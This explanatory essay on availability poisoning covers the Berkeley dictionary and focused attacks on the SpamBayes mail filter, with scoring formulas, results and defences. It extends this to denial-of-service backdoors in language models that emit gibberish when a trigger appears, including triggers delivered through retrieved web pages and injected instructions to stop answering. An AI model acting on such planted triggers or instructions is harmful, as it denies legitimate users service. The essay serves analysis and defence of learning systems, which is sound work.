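# Poisoning that makes a learning system useless, from spam-filter dictionary attacks to denial-of-service backdoors in language models

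## What does it mean to attack a learning system's availability?

An availability attack on a machine-learning system is an attempt to stop its legitimate users from getting useful service from it. An attacker can do this by data poisoning, which means changing or adding training data (the examples the system learns from) so that the trained system behaves as the attacker wants. In 2008 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, poisoned an email filter until it threw away legitimate mail. Since 2024 other researchers have poisoned language models, the programs behind chatbots, so that they write gibberish whenever their input contains a particular string. Both groups spoke of making a system useless, but whether they carried out the same kind of attack depends on what "availability" means for a system that learns.

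### A mail filter and a chatbot

A mail filter sorts incoming messages into spam and ham, the usual word for legitimate email. A program builds the filter from labeled messages by counting which words occur in each kind, then uses the counts to estimate how strongly each word indicates spam. Both spam and ordinary mail change over time, so whoever runs the filter has to retrain it on recent messages, perhaps every week. Anyone who knows the email address, including an attacker, can send some of those messages.

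In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker can send email that the victim will later use for training. They call this the contamination assumption. It is modest, because the attacker doesn't need to break into anything or deceive whoever labels the email. The poisonous messages really are spam and enter the training set as spam.

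A chatbot's developer trains the underlying language model in two stages, both of which use text from outsiders. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or agent, using example conversations and judgements about which answers people prefer. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, point out that anyone can edit a Wikipedia article or post on Reddit, and that pretraining datasets are too large to verify fully, whereas developers often check post-training data by hand. But outside contractors often supply post-training data, and Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that an attacker could infiltrate them.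 Researchers know less about how practical that would be.

Recovering from poisoning is much harder for a large language model than for a mail filter. An administrator who finds bad messages in a filter's training set can delete them and retrain cheaply, but repeating a language model's pretraining to remove poison discovered afterwards costs far more.

### The three axes

The vocabulary for these attacks comes from *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), which classifies attacks on learning systems along three axes.

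- **Influence.** A causative attack alters the training process through influence over the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes the finished system, for instance by sending it test messages to see what gets through.
- **Security violation.** An integrity attack produces false negatives: the system passes something hostile as normal. An availability attack produces so many errors, false negatives and false positives alike, that the system becomes effectively unusable.
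- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one input or a small set of them. An indiscriminate attack concerns a very general class. Barreno and colleagues describe this axis as a continuous spectrum.

Their running example was an intrusion detection system, a program that watches network traffic for break-ins. The causative half of the scheme applies to a mail filter as follows.

| Causative attack | Integrity | Availability |
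|---|---|---|
| **Targeted** | The filter lets through one chosen spam message | The filter blocks one chosen kind of ham, such as a competitor's bids |
| **Indiscriminate** | The filter lets through some spam, no matter which | The filter makes so many mistakes that the user switches it off |

The right-hand column holds two attacks that Nelson and colleagues later built. The dictionary attack is indiscriminate and fills spam with a whole vocabulary list. The focused attack is targeted, using words that the attacker expects in one particular legitimate message.

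Nelson and colleagues also tightened the definition. For a mail filter, an availability violation became a false positive, a legitimate message (ham) that the filter labels as spam. This is easier to measure than whether a filter is "effectively unusable", and it matches what users care about, since a spam message in the inbox wastes a few seconds while a bid in the spam folder may lose a contract. But a filter can be useless without producing any false positives. SpamBayes, the filter they attacked, can also label a message "unsure", and they observe that a filter that is unsure about every message saves its user no time. They therefore treat ham labeled unsure as nearly as bad as ham labeled spam.

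The attacker may make the filter block ham only so that the victim sees more spam. If the filter blocks enough ham, the victim turns it off or starts reading through the spam folder, and sees more spam either way. Barreno and colleagues make the same point about intrusion detection, where an attacker may ruin the detector so that the administrator disables it. Such an attacker reduces availability to achieve what an integrity attack would have achieved directly.

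### When the system writes text

A false positive is possible only where there is a yes-or-no decision and a right answer to compare it with. A chatbot asked to summarise a contract has thousands of acceptable answers and many ways to give a worthless one. It can produce random characters, refuse, or never stop writing.

The 2025 edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reference taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines availability attacks separately for predictive and generative systems. An availability attack on a system that classifies or predicts disrupts other users' access to its services. On a system that generates content, it disrupts "timely and consistent access to its outputs or functionality". Neither definition mentions a number of errors. The test is whether someone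 with a legitimate purpose can still use the system for it.

This is a better definition for a chatbot, but it leaves experimenters without a ready measure. For gibberish they mostly use perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is to a language model. If a judge model assigns probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ to the $N$ tokens of a text, its perplexity is

$$(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N)^{-1/N}.$$

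A text in which every token had probability 1 in 100 would have a perplexity of 100. Ordinary prose scores far lower and random text far higher, so Zhang and colleagues count any response above 100 as gibberish. But perplexity doesn't measure whether a fluent answer is useful. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is very predictable English, so a model that refuses every request would easily pass a perplexity test while being as unavailable as one that outputs noise.

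A fluent but false summary of the contract is an integrity problem rather than an availability problem, because its reader thinks the system is working and acts on the result. A reader who gets a page of random characters at least knows that they don't have a summary.

### A backdoor that denies service

The 2008 mail filter failed for everyone, all the time. The recent attacks on language models instead use a backdoor, which is behaviour that the model learns in training and shows only when a particular string or circumstance, called the trigger, is present. The payload is what the model does once triggered. If the payload is useless output, such as gibberish, refusal or endless text, the backdoor is a denial-of-service backdoor. Experimenters often report an attack success rate, the share of triggered trials in which the payload appears. Souly and colleagues add that the attacker must keep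 the backdoor covert, so the model has to keep its normal behaviour and abilities whenever the trigger is absent.

On the Berkeley axes, this attack is causative because it works through training data, and it is an availability attack because the user gets nothing usable. Its trigger also makes it targeted, though not quite in the sense that Barreno and colleagues meant in 2006. They had in mind a target among the inputs, such as one message or one network service. With a backdoor, any question can fail if the trigger accompanies it, and the same question succeeds without it, so the attack is indiscriminate about what the user asks.

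A denial-of-service backdoor becomes an availability attack only if the trigger reaches a legitimate user's conversation. If the trigger is a meaningless string that only the attacker knows, and the attacker types it into a chatbot and receives gibberish, nobody else has lost anything. In their discussion of predictive systems, Vassilev and colleagues remark that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control over inputs at the time of use as well as over training data.

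The trigger can reach a model through retrieval, since many chatbots fetch web pages or documents into the model's input to answer from them. Zhang and colleagues imagine a publisher who puts the trigger string on its own pages so that a model that retrieves them cannot produce meaningful text about the publisher's proprietary material. Users who don't know the trigger then get gibberish, but only for questions that lead to those pages. An attacker can also choose a trigger word that users already type.

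That second route involves a trade-off between staying hidden and denying service widely. In their glossary, Vassilev and colleagues write that a trojan (another name for a backdoor) works only if its trigger is rare in normal operation, since otherwise the system's performance suffers and users grow suspicious. A trigger common enough to deny service to many people would probably also turn up in the developer's testing. An attacker who poisons a mail filter to get it switched off doesn't face this trade-off, because that attack works by doing conspicuous damage.

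### Where the NIST taxonomy puts it

The index of the 2025 edition lists data poisoning under availability violations for both predictive and generative systems. It lists backdoor poisoning under integrity for predictive systems, and under integrity and privacy for generative systems. The index alone would be weak evidence, because a June 2025 note on the publication page for Vassilev and colleagues reports an error on the index's first page. But the body of the document is consistent with the index. It says that availability poisoning typically degrades a model on all inputs, while targeted and backdoor poisoning cause integrity violations on a small set of them.

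The closest example to a denial-of-service backdoor in the text is poisoning that makes a generative model "produce degenerate outputs" when a query contains a trigger word or phrase. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as targeted poisoning, and therefore as an attack on integrity.

Classifying gibberish on cue as an integrity violation is defensible. They define an integrity violation as forcing a system to misperform and to produce output that aligns with the attacker's objective, and a backdoor that triggers gibberish does exactly that. But a mail filter poisoned to block ham also meets this definition, so the definition cannot be what separates the two categories. Attacks seem to be sorted by breadth instead, with those that hurt everything under availability and those that hurt a few inputs under integrity. That probably made sense when backdoors were in image classifiers, where the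 payload was a wrong label, which is an integrity failure under any definition, but it fits badly when the payload can be no answer at all.

They also don't apply the breadth rule everywhere. They count blocking one particular capability as an availability attack when it is done through indirect prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads while it works. Their section on availability poisoning includes an attack on detectors in industrial control systems meant to let real attacks pass unnoticed, which the Berkeley researchers would have called an integrity attack.

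How an attack is classified matters in practice because it guides what a defender looks for. Vassilev and colleagues state that availability poisoning is usually detectable from standard performance metrics, since it degrades them so much. That is true of the ruined mail filter but not of a denial-of-service backdoor. When Zhang and colleagues left the trigger out, the perplexity of their poisoned models' answers was indistinguishable from that of clean models' answers. A defender who expects an availability attack to cause visible damage will look in the wrong place, and one who assumes that a backdoor violates integrity may not think to test for gibberish. The Berkeley axes describe this kind of attack somewhat better because they separate the kind of harm from its breadth.

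### Flooding, injected instructions and decay

The phrase "denial of service" comes from network security, where it commonly means flooding a server with requests until it cannot respond. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes the availability of language models entirely in these terms: keeping up service under floods of prompts, very long inputs, expensive loops of tool calls, and "denial-of-wallet" attacks, which run up the victim's computing bill. NIST's taxonomy also includes energy-latency attacks, in which queries make a model use far more energy and time than it should. None of these attacks requires access to training data.

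Unlike a flood of requests, which ends when the requests stop, a backdoor stays in the model. Limiting the rate of requests does nothing against it, since the server may be working normally while it returns gibberish at full speed. A backdoor that makes the model produce endless text uses up computation much as a flood does, but the cause still lies in training. The terminology remains unsettled. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define integrity partly as the correctness of the model's behaviour, so under their definitions a model that promptly returns nonsense would count as an integrity failure.

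Indirect prompt injection can produce the same symptom, for instance through a web page with a hidden instruction to stop answering. This can work even on a model with clean training data, because the page contains the whole attack. In the publisher's scheme, the page contains only the trigger, which has no effect on a model without the matching backdoor.

Learning systems also get worse with no attacker involved. Barreno and colleagues note that much of machine learning assumes stationarity, meaning that future data will resemble the training set. Mail changes over time, so a filter that nobody retrains becomes outdated. A web corpus can also fill up with junk that no one wrote with a model in mind. Vassilev and colleagues leave such flaws out of their taxonomy, which covers only deliberate interference. However, Barreno and colleagues warn that gradual causative attacks may be difficult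 to detect. If a filter blocks slightly more ham each week, its performance chart looks the same whether an attacker or a change in the mail is responsible. To find the cause, an administrator has to trace where the training messages came from.

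## How did a dictionary of words make a spam filter useless?

Nelson and colleagues poisoned SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes counted the words in its training mail correctly both before and after the attack, which exploited no programming error. Simple arithmetic is almost enough to explain how those correct counts led it to throw away legitimate mail.

### From word counts to a verdict

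SpamBayes breaks each training message into tokens, which here are words, pieces of web addresses and elements of the header (the lines that record sender, subject and route). It notes only whether a token occurs in a message and ignores repeats. For a token $w$, let $N_S(w)$ be the number of spam messages that contain it and $N_S$ the number of spam messages altogether, with $N_H(w)$ and $N_H$ the same counts for ham. The raw score compares how common the token is in the two kinds of mail:

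$$p(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}$$

A token scores 1 if it occurs only in spam, 0 if it occurs only in ham, and 0.5 if it is equally common in both.

Raw scores are unreliable for rare tokens. If a misspelling has turned up once, in a spam message, its raw score is 1, the same as for a word that appears in a thousand spam messages and no ham. SpamBayes therefore uses a correction by Gary Robinson, which pulls every score towards a neutral value $x$:

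$$q(w) = \frac{s\,x + n(w)\,p(w)}{s + n(w)}$$

Here $n(w)$ is the number of training messages that contain the token, and $s$ sets the strength of the pull toward $x$. Nelson's 2010 dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, lists the defaults as $x = 0.5$ and $s = 1$. With those values, the correction is equivalent to adding one imaginary message that is half spam and half ham. The misspelling's score drops from 1 to 0.75, while the score of the word seen in a thousand messages barely changes.

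To judge a new message, SpamBayes takes the tokens whose scores lie furthest from 0.5, up to 150 of them, and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the scores by Fisher's method, a statistical technique for pooling independent tests. Roughly, it multiplies the $k$ scores together and asks how often $k$ random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a product that small. It does this once with the scores $q$ and once with $1-q$:

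$$S = 1 - F_{2k}\Big(-2\sum_w \ln q(w)\Big), \qquad H = 1 - F_{2k}\Big(-2\sum_w \ln\,(1-q(w))\Big)$$

$F_{2k}$ is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom, which supplies the "how often". Strong ham tokens push $S$ towards 0, and strong spam tokens push $H$ towards 0. The message's final score is

$$I = \frac{1 + S - H}{2},$$

which runs from 0 for ham to 1 for spam. At the default settings SpamBayes labels a message ham if $I$ is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and unsure in between.

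The wide unsure band helps an attacker. A message with strong evidence on both sides has $S$ and $H$ both near 0, so it scores about 0.5. An attacker can therefore move a legitimate message out of the ham band by creating enough evidence that it is spam, without erasing the evidence that it is legitimate.

### What 101 messages do to a word

Suppose the training set holds 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and an attacker sends 101 more, each containing the same long list of ordinary words. SpamBayes trains on them as spam. Every word on the list now occurs in at least 101 of the 5,101 spam messages, or about 2%.

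This changes a word's score more when the word is rare in ham. A word that had appeared in 20 ham messages (0.4% of ham) and no spam had a raw score of 0. Its raw score is now about 0.83, so it has changed from evidence for ham to evidence for spam. The raw score of a word that had appeared in 1,000 ham messages (20% of ham) and 50 spam messages rises only from about 0.05 to 0.13. The next table applies both formulas to these two words and a few others (the arithmetic is illustrative and doesn't come from the experiments).

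| Ham messages with the word | Spam messages with the word | Score $q$ before | Score $q$ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.985 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

The damage comes from the less common ham words, which might be surnames, product names or technical terms that appear in a few dozen legitimate messages at most. With 101 attack messages, a word scores toward spam if it appears in fewer than about 100 of the 5,000 ham messages. A word at that threshold scores 0.50 and SpamBayes ignores it, so the attack has removed some evidence for ham without adding any for spam.

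Robinson's correction doesn't help, because it counts only as much as a single message and the attacker has sent 101. Nelson traces the weakness to two assumptions in the design. SpamBayes scores each token separately, and it counts only tokens present in a message. As a result, a rare token's score is based on very little evidence, so a few new messages can change it a lot.

The attack's effect on a whole message depends on the message's mix of words. Suppose ten tokens count in a legitimate email, some like the word from 20 ham messages and the rest like the word from 1,000. Before the attack, the email scores practically 0 whatever the mix. Afterwards, if three of the ten are the less common kind, it scores 0.09 and is still ham. With four it scores 0.22, which is unsure, and with eight it scores 0.93, which is spam. Real messages usually have many more tokens. Some come from the header,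 where the attacker has little influence, and these still count in a legitimate message's favour.

### Why a longer list is better

The attacker wants the next legitimate message to score as high as possible but doesn't know exactly which words it will contain. Nelson and colleagues write the problem as

$$\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p}\,[\,I_a(m)\,],$$

where $a$ is the attack message, $m$ is the next legitimate message, $I_a$ is the score after training on $a$, and $p$ describes what the attacker knows about the words in $m$.

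Adding a word to the attack message doesn't change the score of any other word, and when a token's score rises, the score of a message that contains it never falls. An extra word in the attack can therefore only raise the expected score or leave it unchanged, so the best attack message contains every token.

Nelson later qualified the second observation. SpamBayes picks out at most 150 tokens, so a change in one score can change which tokens it counts, and the total isn't strictly monotone. The rule that more words never hurt the attacker therefore holds for most tokens, but not all. Leaving a word out slightly hurts the attacker, because each attack message increases the number of spam messages and makes the missing word slightly rarer in spam. If the attacker omitted the word from 1,000 ham messages, its raw score would fall from 0.048 to 0.047.

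Nobody can send an email containing every possible token, so the optimal attack can only be simulated. An attacker who knows only that the victim reads English can approximate it with a dictionary. The Berkeley team used the 98,568-entry word list from GNU Aspell, a free spelling checker. In another version, they used the 90,000 most frequent words from a collection of posts to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. That list includes slang and common misspellings that dictionaries leave out.

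The Usenet list fits real mail better even though it is shorter. Nelson counted about 26,600 of its words in the email collection that the team used for testing, against about 16,100 from the Aspell dictionary. So more than four-fifths of the dictionary had no chance of affecting the result. (The sources disagree about how far the two lists overlap. Nelson and colleagues put it at around 61,000 words in 2008 and Nelson at 26,800 in 2010.)

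Nelson also describes a trade-off in choosing words. Rare words are the easiest to turn into spam indicators but the least likely to appear in the victim's next message. The most useful words for the attacker are common enough to turn up in ordinary mail but uncommon enough that 101 attack messages can outweigh their history in legitimate mail.

### How the words get into the training set

All this depends on the contamination assumption, which Nelson and colleagues restrict in two ways. The attacker can write anything in the body of a message but has only limited control over the header. The filter always learns the attack messages as spam, and the attacker could do more if it learned some of them as ham.

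A victim might train the filter in several ways. If it retrains on all incoming mail, the attack messages enter the training set automatically. If someone labels the training messages by hand, the attack messages still enter the set, correctly marked as spam, so better labelling gives no protection. The attack is hardest when the victim trains only on the filter's mistakes, because an attack message must then get past the current filter before it can do any harm.

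Even that may not be much of an obstacle, since spammers add ordinary words to slip past filters. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes a white paper from the email-security company Postini. Two years before the Berkeley experiments, Postini claimed that legitimate-looking words could carry spam through a filter, and that when users then corrected the mistake, the filter would give those words a spammy score and start blocking real mail. Nelson and colleagues also acknowledge that Newsome, Karp and Song proposed in 2006 adding spurious features to malicious training examples so that a detector would block harmless traffic. Newsome and colleagues had not tried that attack on a real system.

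The Berkeley team does not address the possibility that a victim looks through the training set and removes odd-looking messages. They expect that an attacker could adapt to checks on message size or word frequency, but they did not test this in the 2008 work.

### The experiment

The team used test mail from the 2005 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations in which research groups compare their systems on shared data. The collection holds 39,399 ham and 52,790 spam messages and is based on the email of the energy company Enron. The team drew inboxes of 10,000 messages from it, half of them spam. They split each inbox into ten parts, trained SpamBayes on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. Then they added increasing numbers of attack messages to the training data and measured how much of the test ham SpamBayes labeled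 as spam or unsure.

Nelson and colleagues reported that SpamBayes misclassified 36% of ham when an attacker used the Usenet word list and controlled 1% of the training messages. Nelson's own figures cover four word lists at the same level of control, or 101 attack messages, and his figure for the Usenet list is one percentage point higher.

| Words in each attack message | Ham labeled spam or unsure |
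|---|---|
| Every possible token (simulated) | 96% |
| 90,000 most frequent Usenet words | 37% |
| 25,000 most frequent Usenet words | 19% |
| 98,568 Aspell words | 18% |

Inboxes of 2,000 messages with 75% spam gave similar results. The shortest list did as well as the full dictionary with about a quarter of the words. But the 65,000 less frequent Usenet words that it leaves out account for nearly half of the longer list's effect.

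These percentages combine ham labeled as spam with ham labeled as unsure, which a user may experience differently. Nelson reports the two errors separately for smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% contamination. SpamBayes labeled 24% of ham as spam and 29% as unsure after the Usenet attack, and 12% and 23% after the Aspell attack, so the unsure label was the more common error in both cases. The combined rates are also higher than in the large inboxes, probably because more of the words in a new message are rare in a smaller training set.

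The Aspell attack made the filter misplace 18% of legitimate mail, and the Usenet attack made it misplace 37%. The researchers thought that most users would gain nothing from keeping such a filter on. They didn't test this on users, but their judgement seems fair. Someone who receives 50 legitimate messages a day would have to look for 9 of them among the spam and unsure mail after the Aspell attack, or about 18 after the Usenet attack, and the filter was supposed to save them from sorting through that mail.

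### One percent of the messages, three quarters of the text

Nelson and colleagues point out that the attack messages were a small share of the messages but a large share of the tokens, so the figure of 1% understates the size of the attack. At 204 attack messages, about 2% of the training set, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail combined, and the Aspell attack contained 7 times as many.

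Halving those figures gives an estimate for the 1% level. The attack messages then contain about 3.2 to 3.5 times as many tokens as the original data, or 76 to 78% of all the tokens SpamBayes trained on (calculated from the paper's numbers). By the same calculation, an ordinary message in the collection had somewhat under 300 tokens, so one attack message was about as long as 300 ordinary ones.

The number of messages is still the right measure of the filter's weakness. SpamBayes counts how many messages contain a word, so a message of 90,000 words adds one to the spam count of every word in it, just as a message of 50 words does. The attack needs so few messages because the filter does not adjust for length. But the token figure, rather than the 1%, should be used for comparison with the share of poisoned text in a language model's training data.

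An attacker who worries that a 90,000-word message will attract attention can split the list across several messages. Nelson notes that using more messages with fewer tokens in each has a similar effect. Fewer than 1% of the ham messages in the TREC collection had more than 5,000 tokens, so 5,000 might be a sensible limit for an inconspicuous message. At that limit, the Usenet list would take 18 messages, and putting every word into 101 spam messages would take 1,818, or about 15% of the enlarged training set instead of 1% (again by arithmetic).

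### Blocking one message

An attacker who knows something about a particular message doesn't need the giant word list. Suppose several companies are bidding for a contract and one wants the customer to miss a rival's bid. It sends the customer spam containing the names of the rival firm, its products and its employees. If bids follow a standard template, it can copy that wording too. When the customer's filter next retrains, those words become evidence of spam, and the filter may mark the rival's bid as spam when it arrives.

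This is the focused attack, which solves the same maximisation problem as the dictionary attack but with $p$ concentrated on the words of one message. The attacker can also add unrelated words to the attack messages to disguise their purpose, since these words don't affect the targeted ones. The filter still handles nearly all other mail normally, so the customer has no obvious reason to suspect it.

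The first tests targeted 20 randomly chosen ham messages and used an inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. Nelson and colleagues simulated partial knowledge by letting the attacker guess each token of the target with a fixed probability. With 300 attack messages and 30% of the tokens guessed, the label changed for 60% of the targets. They describe 300 messages as 16% of the training set, but 300 is 6% of 5,000. With 100 attack messages and a 50% chance of guessing each token, SpamBayes misclassified the target 32% of the time.

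Nelson reran the experiment with two changes. The attacker now knew a fixed share of each target's tokens, instead of a share that varied by chance between targets, and every target had more than 100 tokens. The attack became considerably more effective. With 101 attack messages in an inbox of 10,000 and half of the tokens known, SpamBayes labeled the target spam or unsure more than 90% of the time.

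A further set of 35 attacks on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, with 1% contamination, covers the range from slight knowledge to complete knowledge:

| Share of the target's tokens guessed | Target labeled ham | Unsure | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

One percent of 1,000 messages is only about ten emails. These were of ordinary length, so they also made up about 1% of the text, unlike the emails in the dictionary attack.

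How well this would hide a bid depends on where the victim's email program puts messages the filter labels unsure. Some programs move them to a separate folder, which users may check from time to time, and others leave them in the inbox. If they stay in the inbox, an attacker who knows half of the bid's tokens hides it less than a quarter of the time, and would need to know nearly all of the text to block it reliably.

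That requirement is hard to meet for a competitor's bid but easier for an automatic message that anyone can look up. In *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz (2017) applied the idea to Helios, an online voting system that emails voters the credentials they need to vote. A voter who never sees the invitation can't vote, and Helios takes no action when someone doesn't vote. An attacker who kept invitations from selected voters might therefore change the result of an election without visibly disrupting it.

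Jonker and colleagues set up four Helios elections and chose three administrative emails from each. Their attack messages mixed words from the invitation template, such as "election", "voter" and "password", with typical spam vocabulary. They trained the filter on 40 of these messages, one at a time, and checked the scores of the genuine emails after each. A few attack messages raised those scores drastically. The test ran in an isolated environment with no people involved, and the paper lists the conditions the attack would need to work in a real election. One is that the targeted voters would have to ignore the missing invitation.

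They used Bogofilter rather than SpamBayes, so the focused attack works on more than one program. The textbook chapter *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019) lists Bogofilter, the Thunderbird email program's junk filter and SpamAssassin's learning component as using the same underlying algorithm. They differ mainly in how they divide messages into tokens. SpamAssassin combines its learned score with other checks, so an attack on the learning component alone would probably do less damage there.

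### What the attacker gains

The company that hides a rival's bid has a clear motive and only needs the victim not to pay attention. The motive for a dictionary attack is less direct, because a spammer wants people to see advertisements, and blocking legitimate mail doesn't show them any.

The attack makes the filter catch more spam. In Nelson's tests with inboxes of about 1,000 messages, SpamBayes labeled 80% of spam correctly before any attack and 99% after the Usenet attack. This is expected, because the filter has learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam, and spam contains ordinary words too. The spammer is therefore worse off as long as the filter stays on.

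The spammer gains only when users switch the filter off or search the spam folder for lost mail. In the main scenario Nelson and colleagues describe, an organization trains one shared filter on all its users' mail, so a dictionary attack on a few addresses would spoil the filter for everyone.

*Misleading Learners* (Nelson and colleagues, 2009) added a third attack, which gets spam delivered more directly. The attacker sends messages with innocent text under a spammer's headers and hopes that the victim trains the filter on them as ham. When these messages made up 1% of the training set, they caused SpamBayes to misclassify more than 80% of the spam that later arrived with similar headers. But the attack requires the victim to mislabel the attacker's mail, which Nelson and colleagues considered a less compelling scenario.

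The dictionary attack avoids that difficulty but has a drawback for the spammer who uses it. Once the victim switches off the filter, every other spammer's messages can reach the inbox too.

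## Could the spam filter be defended, and was the attack ever used?

Nelson and colleagues tested two defences alongside their attacks. Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) keeps harmful messages out of the training set. The dynamic threshold defence lets them in but changes how the filter turns scores into labels. The researchers described both sets of experiments as preliminary.

### Testing a message before learning from it

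RONI measures what a message does to the filter before the filter learns from it for good. For each candidate message, the procedure is:

1. Draw 20 messages at random from the existing training mail as a small training set, and 50 more as a validation set.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Run both filters on the 50 validation messages, whose correct labels are known, and count how many more mistakes the second filter makes.
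4. Do this five times with fresh draws and average the results.
5. Discard the candidate if the average damage is too large.

Training the filter on only 20 messages makes the damage from a single dictionary message visible. In an inbox of 10,000 messages, one dictionary message barely moves the score of a word that has already appeared in 20 legitimate emails. With 20 training messages, most of the words in the validation mail are new to the filter, so it gives them the neutral score of 0.5 and ignores them. If one dictionary message containing those words is added, their scores rise well above 0.6 and the filter counts them as evidence of spam.

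Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack, repeating each variant 15 times. It caught every attack message and flagged none of the ordinary spam. The least harmful dictionary message reduced the number of ham messages the filter labeled correctly by an average of 6.8, out of about 25 in the validation set. The most harmful ordinary spam message reduced it by 4.4, so any cut-off between the two figures separates the groups perfectly.

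That perfect score may overstate RONI's accuracy, because the researchers seem to have found the gap in the same messages on which they report success, and zero false alarms in 120 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. RONI also tests messages one at a time. An attacker who splits the word list across 18 messages would presumably do less damage with each, perhaps little enough to pass, but the 2008 paper reports no test of this. RONI also needs mostly clean mail to sample from, since one more attack message changes little in a filter that has already learned from several.

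The cost is modest for a mail filter. Checking 10,000 messages would mean training at least 50,000 tiny filters, each of which then labels 50 messages. (Doing anything similar for a language model, which takes far longer to train, is another matter.)

RONI failed against the focused attack, whose messages Nelson and colleagues could not distinguish from ordinary spam. The validation set contains only mail that has already arrived, so it doesn't include the future message that the attack targets. If the target is a rival's bid, poisoning the names of the rival's products and staff may not change how the filter classifies any of the 50 validation messages. A customer who kept earlier bids from the same company could add them to the validation set, but would first have to guess which correspondent an attacker wanted to block.

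### Moving the thresholds

SpamBayes normally uses fixed score thresholds of 0.15 and 0.9 to sort mail into ham (legitimate mail), unsure and spam. A dictionary attack raises the scores of ham, but tends to raise those of spam too. If ham still scored lower than spam after the attack, the filter could separate them again with higher thresholds.

To find those thresholds, Nelson and colleagues split the training mail in half, trained a filter on one half and used it to score the other. For any possible threshold $t$, they calculated

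$$g(t) = \frac{N_{S,<}(t)}{N_{S,<}(t) + N_{H,>}(t)},$$

where $N_{S,<}(t)$ is the number of spam messages that score below $t$ and $N_{H,>}(t)$ is the number of ham messages that score above it. Both groups are on the wrong side of the threshold, and $g$ is the share of them that is spam. It rises as $t$ rises. In one version of the defence, the lower threshold goes where $g$ is 0.05 and the upper one where $g$ is 0.95. If 5 spam messages scored below some value and 95 ham messages scored above it, that value would become the lower threshold.

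With the defence, the filter labeled no ham as spam at any level of attack in the experiment, and it labeled only a moderate amount of ham as unsure. But it labeled nearly all spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up just 1% of the inbox. This is probably because the attack raises ham scores towards spam scores, which are already close to 1 and cannot rise much further. The upper threshold then has to be so high that little spam exceeds it.

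So the user no longer loses legitimate mail, but has to pick some of it out of a folder that also holds almost all the spam. Nelson and colleagues' conclusion lists dynamic thresholds as a successful defence, but they also write that the method failed to separate ham and spam adequately. The second judgement seems better, because the filter is still close to useless for someone who wanted it to save time.

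### What filter developers thought

The paper reached the SpamBayes mailing list in April 2008. In *interesting paper*, a post to that list, Mason (2008), a developer of the SpamAssassin filter, was unsurprised by the attack. He found it very similar to one in a 2004 report, which he hadn't seen spammers use in the four years since. He also wondered how big the messages had to be for so few of them to have such an effect, and suggested limiting the number of tokens a filter learns from each message. He thought RONI might still be worth implementing against the less targeted attack.

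A limit on tokens per message is much simpler than RONI and would probably help a lot. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, which few legitimate messages exceed, an attacker using the Usenet list would need about 18 times as many messages for the same effect. The limit wouldn't stop a focused attack, because its messages are ordinary in length.

Van Gasse (2008), replying in the *interesting paper* thread, wrote that he already did something like RONI by intuition when he trained a filter by hand in Outlook. One careful person could plausibly do this, since they would notice an email containing a whole dictionary. Such manual checking doesn't help an organization that automatically retrains a shared filter on everybody's mail.

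Mason had co-written the earlier report, *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (Stern, Mason and Shepherd, 2004). He and his co-authors added 100 words to the body of every spam message in a public test collection, and two more to the subject line. They drew the words at random from a list of the 1,000 most common in English. Of the messages that their filter then labeled as spam, only 67% were spam, down from 85%. By their figures, the share of legitimate mail that the filter blocked rose from roughly 4% to 10%. When they had the filter discard uninformative words, the attack still worked, but the filter blocked less than 4% of legitimate mail.

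Stern and colleagues didn't consider their attack an immediate danger. It needed all the most active spammers to pad their messages with common words. The researchers compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating even though all would gain if everyone did. Any spammer who declined would get more mail through than their competitors and would weaken the attack for the rest. The attack would also take a very long time to affect a filter that had already learned from plenty of clean mail.

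Mason was right that the idea wasn't new, but the 2008 version doesn't require senders to cooperate. Each message contains a whole vocabulary rather than 100 words, so a single sender can do with 1% of the training mail what the 2004 attack was meant to do with all the spam. The sender still has only a weak motive to do it.

### The word lists that spammers really sent

Many email users in those years received spam that ended in a string of unrelated words. These messages looked like small dictionary attacks, but the sender added innocent words to outweigh ones such as "mortgage" and get that one message past the existing filter. In the Berkeley terms, this is an exploratory integrity attack because it does not tamper with training.

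People used "Bayesian poisoning" for two kinds of attack, which confused the debate about whether it worked. Graham-Cumming distinguished type I attacks, which try to get spam delivered, from type II attacks, which try to cause false positives. He also noticed that vendors' opinions matched their products. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, claimed poisoning worked, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, claimed it had little effect.

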